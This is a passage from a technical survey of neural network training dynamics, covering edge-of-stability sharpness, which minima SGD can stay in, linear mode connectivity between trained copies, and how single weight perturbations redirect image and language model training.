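Cohen and colleagues found that a well-chosen step size does not usually keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$, where pushes die out, for the whole run. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step and so has no SGD noise. The sharpness kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$, a tendency they call progressive sharpening, and then stayed at or just above that value. They call this regime the edge of stability.

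In one of their runs the step size was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. After the sharpness crossed that limit, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, as they would in a bowl that is too steep. The oscillation grew for about 215 steps until the loss jumped. The run would have diverged in a true bowl, but here the loss started falling again, with many short rises.

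Staying below the limit throughout training is possible but very slow. Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, an image classifier, with steps so small that they approximate continuous motion, and its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying below the limit would therefore require a step size of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why such runs don't diverge. Their explanation requires a loss whose curvature varies from place to place. For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 z u^2$, where $u$ and $z$ are weights and $z$ is positive. The curvature in the $u$ direction is $z$. The slope in the $z$ direction is $\tfrac12 u^2$, so gradient descent lowers $z$ whenever $u$ is not zero. Oscillation in $u$ therefore reduces the curvature that caused it, and larger oscillations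 reduce the curvature faster.

For a network, let $u_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $e_t$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues derive the approximation

$$u_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta e_t)\,u_t,\qquad e_{t+1}\approx e_t+\eta\left(p-\tfrac12 r\,u_t^2\right)$$

where $p$ is the strength of progressive sharpening and $r$ the strength of the restoring effect. These equations produce a cycle:

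1. While $u$ is tiny, the sharpness rises steadily and passes the limit.
2. The oscillation grows. At a step size of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, for instance, it grows by 10% per step.
3. Once the displacement exceeds $\sqrt{2p/r}$, the restoring effect outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When the sharpness is below the limit again, the oscillation shrinks. At a sharpness of 190 it loses 10% per step, and the cycle starts over.

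The approximation is a version of the predator-prey equations from ecology, and its cycles neither grow nor shrink. But in the trained networks that Damian and colleagues measured, the cycles settled after a few rounds into a steady oscillation with the sharpness at the limit.

Self-stabilization restores the sharpness but not an earlier set of weights. Damian and colleagues show that the run stays close to a hypothetical one that lowers the loss as usual but cannot enter regions where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In their experiments, the real run stayed near this constrained path throughout training, while it drifted steadily away from the path that infinitely small steps would take. Changing the step size therefore changes the limit on sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut a step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began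 to climb and stopped only when the run was back at the edge of stability.

The proof assumes progressive sharpening, allows only one unstable direction and covers a limited number of steps. With several unstable directions, as real runs eventually have, the motion looked considerably more chaotic. The mechanism can also fail if the initial step size is much too large, because the weights may diverge before the sharpness falls. This is a plausible reason why many schedules start with a warm-up.

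*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for the run's average path, with the oscillations smoothed out. The loss along this path falls steadily even when the measured loss goes up and down. But the equation holds the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$, so it leaves out the recovery itself. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation, which lags behind the sharpness. It reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles in shrinking swings. Both models describe only full-batch training.

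### Which minima SGD can stay in

Each training batch has its own loss surface, and the curvature at a minimum can differ between batches. Training can therefore be stable at a minimum when it uses the average loss but unstable there when it samples batches at random. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) gives an example with one weight, two training examples and a step size of 0.7. The loss is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the average curvature is 2 at both. The two examples each have curvature 2 at $x = 0$, but they have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8 at $x = 1$, where random sampling makes training unstable.

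Full-batch descent multiplies a small displacement by −0.4 per step near either minimum, so it can stay at either one. SGD uses one example per step. At $x = 0$ the factor is −0.4 for both examples. At $x = 1$ it is 0.86 for one and −1.66 for the other, so the squared distance from the minimum grows by about 75% per step on average. One run that started 0.00001 from $x = 1$ left that minimum, went through a burst of high loss, and settled at $x = 0$.

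In general, let $a$ be the average curvature at a minimum and $s$ its standard deviation across the training examples, which Wu and colleagues call the non-uniformity. With one weight and one example per batch, SGD can stay if

$$(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2 s^2\le 1$$

Without the term in $s$, this is the $2/\eta$ condition again. For larger networks and batches of $B$ examples from a much larger dataset, the analysis gives two simpler requirements. The sharpness must be at most $2/\eta$, and the non-uniformity at most about $\sqrt{B}/\eta$. Training with smaller batches therefore cannot stay at some minima where full-batch descent could. The analysis applies where the network fits every example perfectly, since otherwise the gradients of individual batches would keep moving the weights even at the minimum.

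Wu and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network on 1,000 small images of clothing with full-batch gradient descent at a step size of 0.1. It ended at a minimum with a sharpness of 19.7, just below the limit of 20, and a non-uniformity of 45.2. They then switched to SGD at the same step size. The non-uniformity was above the limits for single-example batches (about 10) and batches of four (about 20), and SGD left the minimum in both cases. When they added 200 images with random labels to the training set, the non-uniformity was 51.7, below the limit of about 100 for batches of 100, and SGD stayed at the minimum.

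The escapes took just a few steps, and the only change was to the batch size. Training accuracy dropped, then recovered as the run settled in a flatter area, where the network classified new images about as well as before or slightly better. The loss recovered too, but the run did not return to the minimum it had left.

For the same kind of stability, Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) prove a limit on a measure that combines all the curvatures, not just the largest, and this limit too tightens as the batch gets smaller. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) confirms that reducing the batch size never raises the largest stable step size. It also shows that mini-batch SGD has the same stability threshold as a procedure that usually takes a full-batch step but, with a probability of roughly one over the batch size, takes a single-example step instead. At moderate batch sizes the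 threshold is therefore very close to that of full-batch descent, so the reduction matters most for small batches.

These results describe minima, but a run spends most of its time on the way to one. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that settles at $2/\eta$ during SGD. The sharpness of the full loss does not, as it levels off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. What settles there is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with larger gradients counting for more:

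$$\text{Batch Sharpness}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[g_B^{\top}H_B\,g_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\|g_B\|^2\big]}$$

Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $B$. The experiments cover only image classifiers, mostly with fixed step sizes and without momentum. Follow-ups fill some of the gaps. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism that keeps the full-loss sharpness below $2/\eta$. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the analysis to momentum and cautions that an oscillating loss is not a reliable sign that a mini-batch run has reached its stability limit.

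Andreyev and Beneventano also changed the settings of runs that had already reached the edge. When they raised the step size or reduced the batch size, the loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then settled near the limit for the new settings. When they lowered the step size, Batch Sharpness eventually climbed to the new, higher limit. The sharpness of the full loss also rose, but it levelled off below the value it reaches in runs that use the smaller step size from the start. So although these runs adapted to the new step size, they ended in a different part of the loss surface.

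## Random data order and added gradient noise

SGD noise perturbs a run at every step. The stability conditions near a minimum determine whether a run can stay there despite this noise, but the run has to reach a minimum first. Frankle and colleagues tested whether two copies of a network end up in the same place when trained on their data in different orders. The two copies are compared with each other because noise perturbs both throughout training.

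### Two copies, two data orders

Frankle and colleagues tested five image classifiers. The smallest, LeNet, has 266,000 weights and was trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they first measured the barrier between copies trained with different SGD noise from the first step. They used three sets of starting weights with three runs each, and averaged the nine results.

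Only LeNet was stable from the start, with the error on the line between its copies rising by less than a percentage point. For the other four networks, the error rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Trained VGG-16 networks misclassify about 6% of images, yet averaging the weights of two of them gave a network that did no better than random guessing.

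Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it. The barrier was lower when they copied it later, and all four networks became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Stable if copied at | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
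| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

These times come from error on test images. Measured on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any copying time tested, so the ImageNet figures are less certain than the CIFAR-10 ones. Still, none of the networks had finished learning when it became stable, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their random starting weights than to their final weights.

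The control that gave late copies the full training length indicates that the barrier depends on the state of the network at the time of copying, not on how much training remains. A shortage of training time was already an unlikely explanation in the CIFAR-10 runs, because at least 97% of the steps were left and the step size did not drop until step 32,000. The control would have been more informative for the ImageNet networks, which had already completed a sixth to a fifth of their training, but Frankle and colleagues didn't run it on them.

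They also compared copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at every epoch. Copies that finished without a barrier between them generally had none at any earlier epoch. Sharma and colleagues describe the same pattern and place the change at around epoch 5 for their version of VGG-16. So the noise never pushed these copies out of their shared region.

### What the copies share

The loss recovers in all of the copies. ResNet-20's final accuracy was 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across starting weights, so a run's random data order hardly matters. Copies that separate after the network becomes stable return to the same region whatever the noise, but those that separate earlier end up in different regions.

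In Flint's terms, the target set for the whole run has to be broad, something like "all networks with about 92% accuracy". From step 2,000 onwards we can choose a narrower one, a single connected region of low error. Even this region is large. Copies of ResNet-50 made after it became stable ended up about a quarter as far apart as the network travels during all of its training. For Inception-v3, the fraction was about half. The experiment only tests ordinary SGD noise, so it doesn't establish that a run would stay in its region after a larger perturbation.

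Return in function is the weakest of the three. Frankle and colleagues saw no relation between barriers and the number of images on which two unpruned copies disagreed. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, got a different result by measuring disagreement relative to what chance would produce. If two classifiers have error rates $p$ and $p'$ on $K$ classes and make independent mistakes, they should disagree on a share of the images equal to

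$$Z = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets wrong, and the last covers images that both networks assign to different wrong classes. With 8.3% error each and ten classes, $Z$ is about 15.8%, or 1,580 out of 10,000 images. A ratio of 1 between the actual disagreement and $Z$ means the networks' mistakes are unrelated.

Fort and colleagues found that this ratio fell as they copied the network later, and it kept falling after the barrier had disappeared. They trained for 200 epochs at a constant step size to rule out shrinking steps as the cause. Dividing by $Z$ can't explain the conflict with Frankle and colleagues, since unpruned copies reach about the same error no matter when they separate. The conflict may come partly from how late each group made its copies, because Frankle and colleagues saw fewer disagreements at their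 latest copying times in two variants of ResNet-20. Fort and colleagues also found that copies in the same region still differ noticeably in their answers.

### Why the early phase is sensitive

Fort and colleagues describe the start of training as chaotic. When they copied a ResNet-20 after two to five epochs, the barrier between the copies fell close to zero. This agrees reasonably well with the step 2,000 found by Frankle and colleagues, which is about epoch 5 with 50,000 training images and batches of 128.

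To look for a cause, they measured the neural tangent kernel, which gives the change in the network's output on one image after a small training step on another. If a network's output were a linear function of its weights, the kernel would never change during training. The cross-entropy loss would also be convex in the weights, so there could be no loss barrier between any two runs.

The kernel of a real network changes quickly in the first few epochs and then slowly, at a steady rate. The speed of this change and the barrier between copies of the network fell together. Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally up to some epoch and then replaced them with a linear approximation for the rest of training. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal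 training.

So the region is settled long before the network has learned all the features it needs. The measurements fit the idea that the loss surface is only roughly convex along the path training takes after the first few epochs. They don't prove that the changing kernel causes the sensitivity to noise, as both could follow from something else about early training.

Some of the difference between regions may come from the order of the neurons. Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16 networks with different starting weights and different noise, and the error barrier between the two networks in a pair was about 70 points. Using only the networks at the end of training, they found a single reordering of the neurons that cut the barrier to between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training, so the two runs had followed similar paths. Neuron order may not account for every barrier, as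 reordering did not help with Kwok and colleagues' perturbed copies.

### Which networks are more sensitive

LeNet's stability comes partly from its simple task and architecture. Altıntaş and colleagues started from a network with one hidden layer, which also stays connected on MNIST, and changed one thing at a time. The barrier stayed low when each neuron was connected to only a small patch of the image. It rose when the neurons also shared their weights, as they do in the convolutional layers of most image classifiers. Harder datasets also gave larger barriers, even after allowing for the lower accuracy.

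The test barrier also depended on the optimizer and step size. In the one-hidden-layer network, Adam with a large step size gave a barrier of 2.86 points, and adding a warm-up over the first 5% of training reduced it to 0.23 points. The warm-up shortens only the early steps, so its effect is more evidence that noise determines the region early in training.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, held the SGD noise fixed and varied the data. They randomly split the training images into two halves and trained one copy of a network on each half, starting from the same weights. At every step, the two copies saw different images with the same classes in the same order. With batches of 32 images, networks with one hidden layer stayed connected, while deeper ones generally developed barriers or lost accuracy on the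 line between the two copies' trained weights.

They treat different data as another source of gradient noise, and estimate its strength with an existing formula for SGD noise:

$$g = \eta\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of training examples and $B$ the batch size. With 30,000 examples and a step size of 0.001, $g$ is about 0.94 for batches of 32 and 0.06 for batches of 512. As the formula predicts, larger batches or smaller steps lowered the barrier between ResNets trained on different halves of MNIST, until the networks were connected. Altıntaş and colleagues found that batch size had little effect, but their main network was shallow and had almost no barrier to lower.

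Hepburn and colleagues also found a case where the loss barrier was misleading. The test loss of one three-layer network showed no barrier, yet accuracy on the line between the endpoints fell by about 16%. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that a network fits its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. The endpoints' test loss was already high, and blending them partly lowered it, which hid the drop in accuracy.

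Networks from the same region also shared more mistakes. Pairs of ResNets gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images if they came from one region, compared with about 10% if they had different starting weights. This gap probably exaggerates the region's effect, because some of the same-region networks were blends of the same endpoints.

### Fine-tuned language models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network are not always linearly connected. In earlier work on image classifiers, copies fine-tuned from the same network stayed linearly connected, which supports the idea that the sensitive phase of training is over before fine-tuning starts.

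They studied BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on general text. Some of their networks came from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, who had fine-tuned 100 copies for three epochs on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies gave similar answers on ordinary test data, where an average pair agreed on 93.1% of the labels.

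Their behaviour differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shortcuts give wrong answers. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words may judge that it does. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on this kind of example and measured the loss on ordinary data along the lines between them. The loss stayed low between copies with the same strategy but rose between the two groups.

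They then grouped all the copies using only the barriers between them. They measured each barrier by the highest bump on any part of the line, which catches some bumps that a comparison with the endpoints alone would miss. The copies fell into two groups. The larger group used sentence structure but also relied on a shortcut, tending to accept any grammatical part of the first sentence as a valid conclusion. The smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Group membership predicted the results on HANS much better than the sharpness of the minimum did.

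A similar split appeared in a second task, recognising whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Juneja and colleagues followed these copies during fine-tuning. Copies near the border between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. More training therefore doesn't reliably bring a run back from the poorer strategy. The researchers also looked for a way to reorder the neurons within BERT's attention heads that would align the groups better. They found none, although one may exist.

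For these models, unlike Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers, the region helps predict behaviour. The loss also recovers less fully than it appears to, because the two groups differed somewhat on ordinary data too.

We can't attribute the split to data order alone, because the random seed also set the starting weights of BERT's new output layer. The evidence is also narrower than the paper's general argument. Two of the three tasks have nearly the same format, and in the third, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, copies with an unusual strategy were extremely rare.

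### Adding noise on purpose

Engineers can also add random numbers to every gradient. If $n_t$ is the added noise, the training step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + n_t)$$

One reason to do this is to escape saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. For example, take a network with two weights and the loss

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac14 (y^2-1)^2$$

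It has two perfect minima, at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and a saddle at $(0,0)$ with a loss of 0.25. If a run starts with $y = 0$, plain gradient descent never changes $y$, because the slope in that direction is zero, and the run ends at the saddle.

A tiny push in the $y$ direction changes this. While $y$ is small, each step multiplies it by about $1+\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, a push of 0.001 grows to about 0.12 after 50 steps. The run then settles at the minimum $y=1$ if the push was positive, or $y=-1$ if it was negative. The two minima have the same loss, but the straight line between them passes over the saddle. So the noise makes the run reach low loss more reliably, but also randomizes which minimum it reaches.

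The effect of constant noise near a minimum depends on the curvature. Suppose that the step size is 0.1 and the noise in each gradient entry has a standard deviation of 0.01, so that it moves each weight by about 0.001 per step. In a direction with curvature 1, each step also removes a tenth of the existing displacement, and the standard deviation of the displacement settles at

$$\frac{0.001}{\sqrt{1-0.9^2}} \approx 0.0023$$

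In a flat direction, nothing pulls the weight back. Its displacement is a random walk with a standard deviation of $0.001\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, more than 40 times as far. A network with many flat directions can therefore keep a low loss under added noise while its weights move far from their starting values. Reducing the noise to zero later in training stops the random walk but does not return the weights to those values.

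Theorists also add noise to each training step because it helps them bound how much information about the training examples the final weights can retain. These bounds in turn help them bound the gap between training and test error. But adding noise changes the training algorithm and may affect its performance, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) points out. A guarantee for the noisy algorithm doesn't automatically hold for the one people use.

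### Whether SGD noise improves the final network

Frankle and colleagues found that different samples of SGD noise lead to about the same accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether training with a lot of noise gives a better network than training with little or none, and these results don't settle the question.

*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) argues in favour of noise with an idealized example in which the training loss has two minima. One also does well on new data, while the other is spurious, meaning that it exists only because of which examples happened to be in the training set. The spurious minimum is deeper and wider, so its training loss and flatness both make it look better, but SGD still ended up in the one that does well on new data.

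The gradients of different examples vary less around the good minimum, so SGD's steps are less noisy there. They vary more near the spurious minimum, and the resulting noise tends to drive the run away. This resembles the non-uniformity condition of Wu and colleagues, under which SGD can't stay at a minimum where curvature varies too much between examples.

For comparison, the paper tested gradient descent with added noise that does not depend on the data. It concludes that SGD's noise helps because of how it varies with the training examples. If so, adding random numbers to the gradient is not a substitute for small batches. The experiment proves that the mechanism is possible, but its landscape was designed to contain a spurious minimum, so it doesn't show how often large networks encounter one.

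*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarizes other evidence for and against the importance of SGD noise. In a simplified type of linear network, SGD noise favours solutions that use fewer weights, while noise-free training does not. Noise also draws training towards simpler subnetworks and flatter minima. However, full-batch gradient descent can match the performance of SGD if the loss explicitly penalizes the size of batch gradients. In those experiments, the benefit came from a preference for certain solutions, which can arise with or without randomness.

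The evidence against a benefit from noise comes from runs that switched from high to low noise partway through. In both convolutional networks and transformers, these runs converged to the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. This supports the "golden path" hypothesis that noise makes a run fluctuate around the path low-noise training would take without changing where that path leads.

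These experiments used the kinds of networks that people train in practice, so they are better evidence about such networks than the simplified examples, at least in the regimes they cover. They are consistent with the early sensitive phase if "the same solution" means the same loss. They are hard to reconcile with it if the phrase means the same region of weight space, because most image classifiers that differ only in their noise from the first step end up in different regions.

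## One small change to the weights

Copies of a network trained on different data orders receive new noise at every step. If they end up in different regions, the cause could be the noise, the state of the network when the copies separated, or the training procedure. To tell these apart, Kwok and colleagues removed the noise, so their two copies differ only by one change to the weights, made at one step.

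This design also lets the experimenter choose the size of the disturbance. It can be far smaller than SGD noise, to find how small a change is enough to redirect a run, or far larger, to test networks that ordinary noise no longer moves out of their region.

### The experiment in five steps

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or pre-trained.
2. Train the network up to step $t$.
3. Copy it and add noise to one copy, so that $\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon$.
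4. Train both copies to the end under identical conditions.
5. Measure how far apart the endpoints are.

The size $\sigma$ is relative to the random starting weights. In a batch perturbation, the direction $\varepsilon$ follows the gradient of a freshly drawn batch, which amounts to one extra training step whose length the experimenter sets. In a Gaussian perturbation, $\varepsilon$ adds a random number to every weight, with a larger spread in layers where the starting weights vary more, so that no layer changes disproportionately.

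A single perturbation should do less damage than continuous noise. Kwok and colleagues scaled a batch perturbation to the size of the SGD noise in one step and compared it with copies that had different noise from that step onwards. The single perturbation did produce lower barriers.

### A small image classifier

Their main test case is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, trained for 25,000 steps, or 64 passes through the data, with a warm-up of 500 steps. Each result is an average over three runs.

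At the very start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% of the size of the weights produced a large barrier between the trained copies. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of this relative size to fewer and fewer weights. Changing one weight out of roughly a million was still enough, even though the change was much smaller than the rounding differences that hardware can introduce.

The sensitivity fades quickly. By step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the same perturbations had much less effect, when the step size had reached only a quarter of its peak. After half the run, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier. Frankle and colleagues had found that ResNet-20 becomes stable to SGD noise early in training, and this experiment shows that it keeps getting more stable afterwards.

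The direction of a perturbation matters only later in training. Networks perturbed at the start developed high barriers with both Gaussian and batch noise, probably because of the state of the untrained network and not an unlucky direction. Later, the networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. A random direction is therefore a mild test of a partly trained network, and passing it doesn't guarantee stability to other kinds of noise.

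Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, but trained copies with higher barriers tended to have more neurons out of place. This correlation was weak, and it disappeared in the transformers that Kwok and colleagues tested, where the matching program found no useful reordering.

Ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several networks, gave another sign that the copies learned different functions. Averaging two identical networks does not improve accuracy. In ResNet-20, the averaged pair became more accurate as the copies' internal features became less alike, so the copies must have made partly different mistakes.

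### The cost of an early push

When the loss is convex, early pushes delay training the least. In the worked example for the bound of Qiao and colleagues, a push at step 5 added 1.5 steps and the same push at step 65 added 43. ResNet-20 shows the opposite pattern when the effect is measured by the region where the run ends, because an early push changes that region and a late one of the same size usually doesn't.

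A small change to the weights can change where a run ends without slowing it down. For example, on the loss with two minima from the discussion of added noise, $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14(y^2-1)^2$, a run that starts at $y = 0.0005$ with a step size of 0.1 ends at $y = 1$. A push of −0.001 at the start moves it to $y = -0.0005$, and by symmetry it then reaches the minimum at $y = -1$ in the same number of steps. About 74 steps into the unperturbed run, $y$ is near 0.5, and only a push of more than 0.5 towards the other minimum would change the endpoint.

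The bound measures progress by distance to one fixed minimum, so a run that converges to a different minimum would count as needing infinitely many extra iterations. If progress is measured by loss instead, the number of extra iterations may be close to zero.

Kwok and colleagues trained every copy for a fixed number of steps and didn't measure iteration cost. An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of it. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in one starting weight of a 14-layer ResNet. After three of the 500 epochs, the accuracy of the changed network and the original differed by 10.4 percentage points. At the end, one scored 90.0% and the other 90.12%. The changed network had therefore recovered within a run of normal length, but these figures don't show when.

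The networks' predictions on individual images didn't recover. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only in such a one-bit change, and pairs disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Networks that differed in their starting weights, data order, random crops and hardware rounding disagreed on 10.7%. On ImageNet the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. But on MNIST, a one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as all the sources of variation together.

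They also tested a linear classifier, for which the cross-entropy loss is convex. A one-bit change never altered a test prediction, and the perturbed run stayed close to the original throughout training. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. This is the clearest evidence that the convex theory holds when its assumptions are met, and that ordinary networks don't meet them.

When they trained networks identically for 50 epochs and only then let the noise differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the noise differed from the start. This need not contradict the idea of a brief sensitive phase, because the spread of accuracies measures differences in the networks' function, while the barrier measures whether they are in the same region, and one can change without the other.

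### Does the gap grow exponentially?

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where a tiny difference between two starting points grows by a constant factor per step. If training behaved like this, the distance between the copies $T$ steps after a push $\varepsilon$ could grow to

$$\|\theta_T-\theta'_T\| \approx \|\varepsilon\|\,e^{\lambda T}$$

The rate $\lambda$, called a Lyapunov exponent, is positive when the copies separate. For gradient descent, the difference between them grows along directions where the loss curves downwards, or upwards with curvature above $2/\eta$.

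Kwok and colleagues looked for this growth in ResNet-20, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over the run. The curves for pushes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable, whereas under the formula a push ten times larger would leave the copies ten times further apart at every step. Kwok and colleagues leave the actual mechanism to future work.

Their result doesn't rule out a short burst of exponential growth near the start. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a difference of size $\delta$ reaches size one after about $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. If the growth rate $\lambda$ were 0.1, this would take 138 steps for a push of one millionth and 69 for a push of one thousandth. Both would look almost immediate on a plot of 25,000 steps. The growth can't last long, because the distance between runs soon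 reaches the size of the region they move within (*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, 2024).

Researchers who measure over short periods do find exponential separation in small networks. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) uses a toy model to show that gradient descent on a non-convex loss can become chaotic if the step size is large enough. Such sensitivity is compatible with efficient training. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks reached 90% validation accuracy in the fewest epochs at the same step size at which nearly all starting points became sensitive.

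### Settings that change the stability

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with one setting changed at a time.

| Change to the standard settings | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of the run instead of 2% | More stable |
| Eight wider layers instead of 20, with a similar number of weights | More stable than with any other single change |
| Adam instead of SGD | Less stable |
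| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step | Less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix |

The last two rows list contradictions within the paper. The poster for the same work agrees with the main text, but that isn't enough to settle them, so the effects of batch size and weight decay are best treated as unknown. Hepburn and colleagues found that larger batches lowered the barrier between copies that were given different images. That could have a different cause, since larger batches reduce the noise between such copies, and the copies here have no such noise.

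No tested setting removed the sensitivity to perturbation in the first steps. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up made training more stable than either change alone, but perturbing the network at initialization still produced a barrier. It is unknown whether an untested combination would remove the sensitivity.

### Limits of the loss barrier

These results rely on a straight line between two endpoints, which can overstate or understate how separated the endpoints are. Zhao and colleagues proved that rescaling neurons can create a high barrier, and weight matching doesn't correct for rescaling.

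Width creates the opposite problem, because a very wide network could pass the barrier test even if the perturbed run had reached an unrelated solution. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening networks enough can remove the barrier between two independently trained models without any reordering, provided that the blended network's outputs are rescaled before they are turned into probabilities (a temperature correction). The blended network then gives the same outputs as an ensemble of the two. The networks that Kwok and colleagues compared were much closer in width, so this may not explain their result.

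The loss can also stay constant along the line between two trained copies while the curvature changes. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a larger ResNet and measured curvature along this line. Changes in curvature mattered more, relative to changes in loss, for copies that separated later. If SGD noise tends to push runs out of sharper areas, as the stability conditions of Wu and colleagues suggest, two copies could be joined by a low-loss line that training would never move either of them along.

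Kwok and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by other researchers that doesn't fit their results, and they don't know why. In it, a "student" network started very close to a randomly initialized "teacher" and moved far away during training, yet stayed in the same linearly connected region as the teacher. Sensitivity at initialization may therefore depend on what the network is learning. The full set of results for training from scratch covers only small image classifiers that stopped at a training loss of about 0.13, before they had fully converged.

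### Fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Pre-trained image classifiers are far more stable than untrained ones. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, then fine-tuned each network on the other dataset for 20,000 steps. For fully pre-trained networks, even a 1% change to the weights at the first step of fine-tuning gave a barrier of at most 0.01. Networks that had completed only 0.24% of their pre-training were nearly as sensitive as untrained ones.

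The copies still ended up far apart. In the networks transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a push of 0.001% at the first step led to a final distance of 39.4, and a push a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases. Training enlarged the difference from even the smallest push to about the same distance, rather than shrinking it as it would in a bowl-shaped loss landscape, but the copies stayed within one region.

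More pre-training doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had completed 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. The version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of five tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). Longer pre-training also made OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, less stable when they fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A vision transformer had barriers about ten times higher with an extra round of training on ImageNet than without it.

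They speculate that long pre-training makes a network fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle. The evidence for this is thin. They note that the most heavily pre-trained BERT had the lowest accuracy on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning, but all the scores were between 44% and 54%, which is about what guessing gives on a two-answer task. After fine-tuning, it had the highest accuracy on all five tasks, so whatever makes it less stable did not make it worse at them. The fine-tuning results are averages of only two runs.

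### Language models trained from scratch

Two later experiments extend the single-perturbation design to language model pre-training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and changed the data instead of the weights. At step 200 of 9,536, when the step size peaked, they replaced one of the 256 text rows in the batch, which changed that batch's gradient by a little over 2%. The run was otherwise identical to a twin run with the same seed, and they repeated the comparison with eight seeds.

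At the end of training, the distance between an altered run and its twin was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds, and the barrier between them was only 3% as high. The altered models had therefore moved a long way from their twins but stayed in the same region, as the pre-trained image classifiers did. Fifty steps after the change, a model that had seen a passage in the new row predicted it measurably better than one that hadn't. By the last step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage. They made the change at the end of the warm-up, 2% of the way through training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model is as sensitive as ResNet-20 in its first steps.

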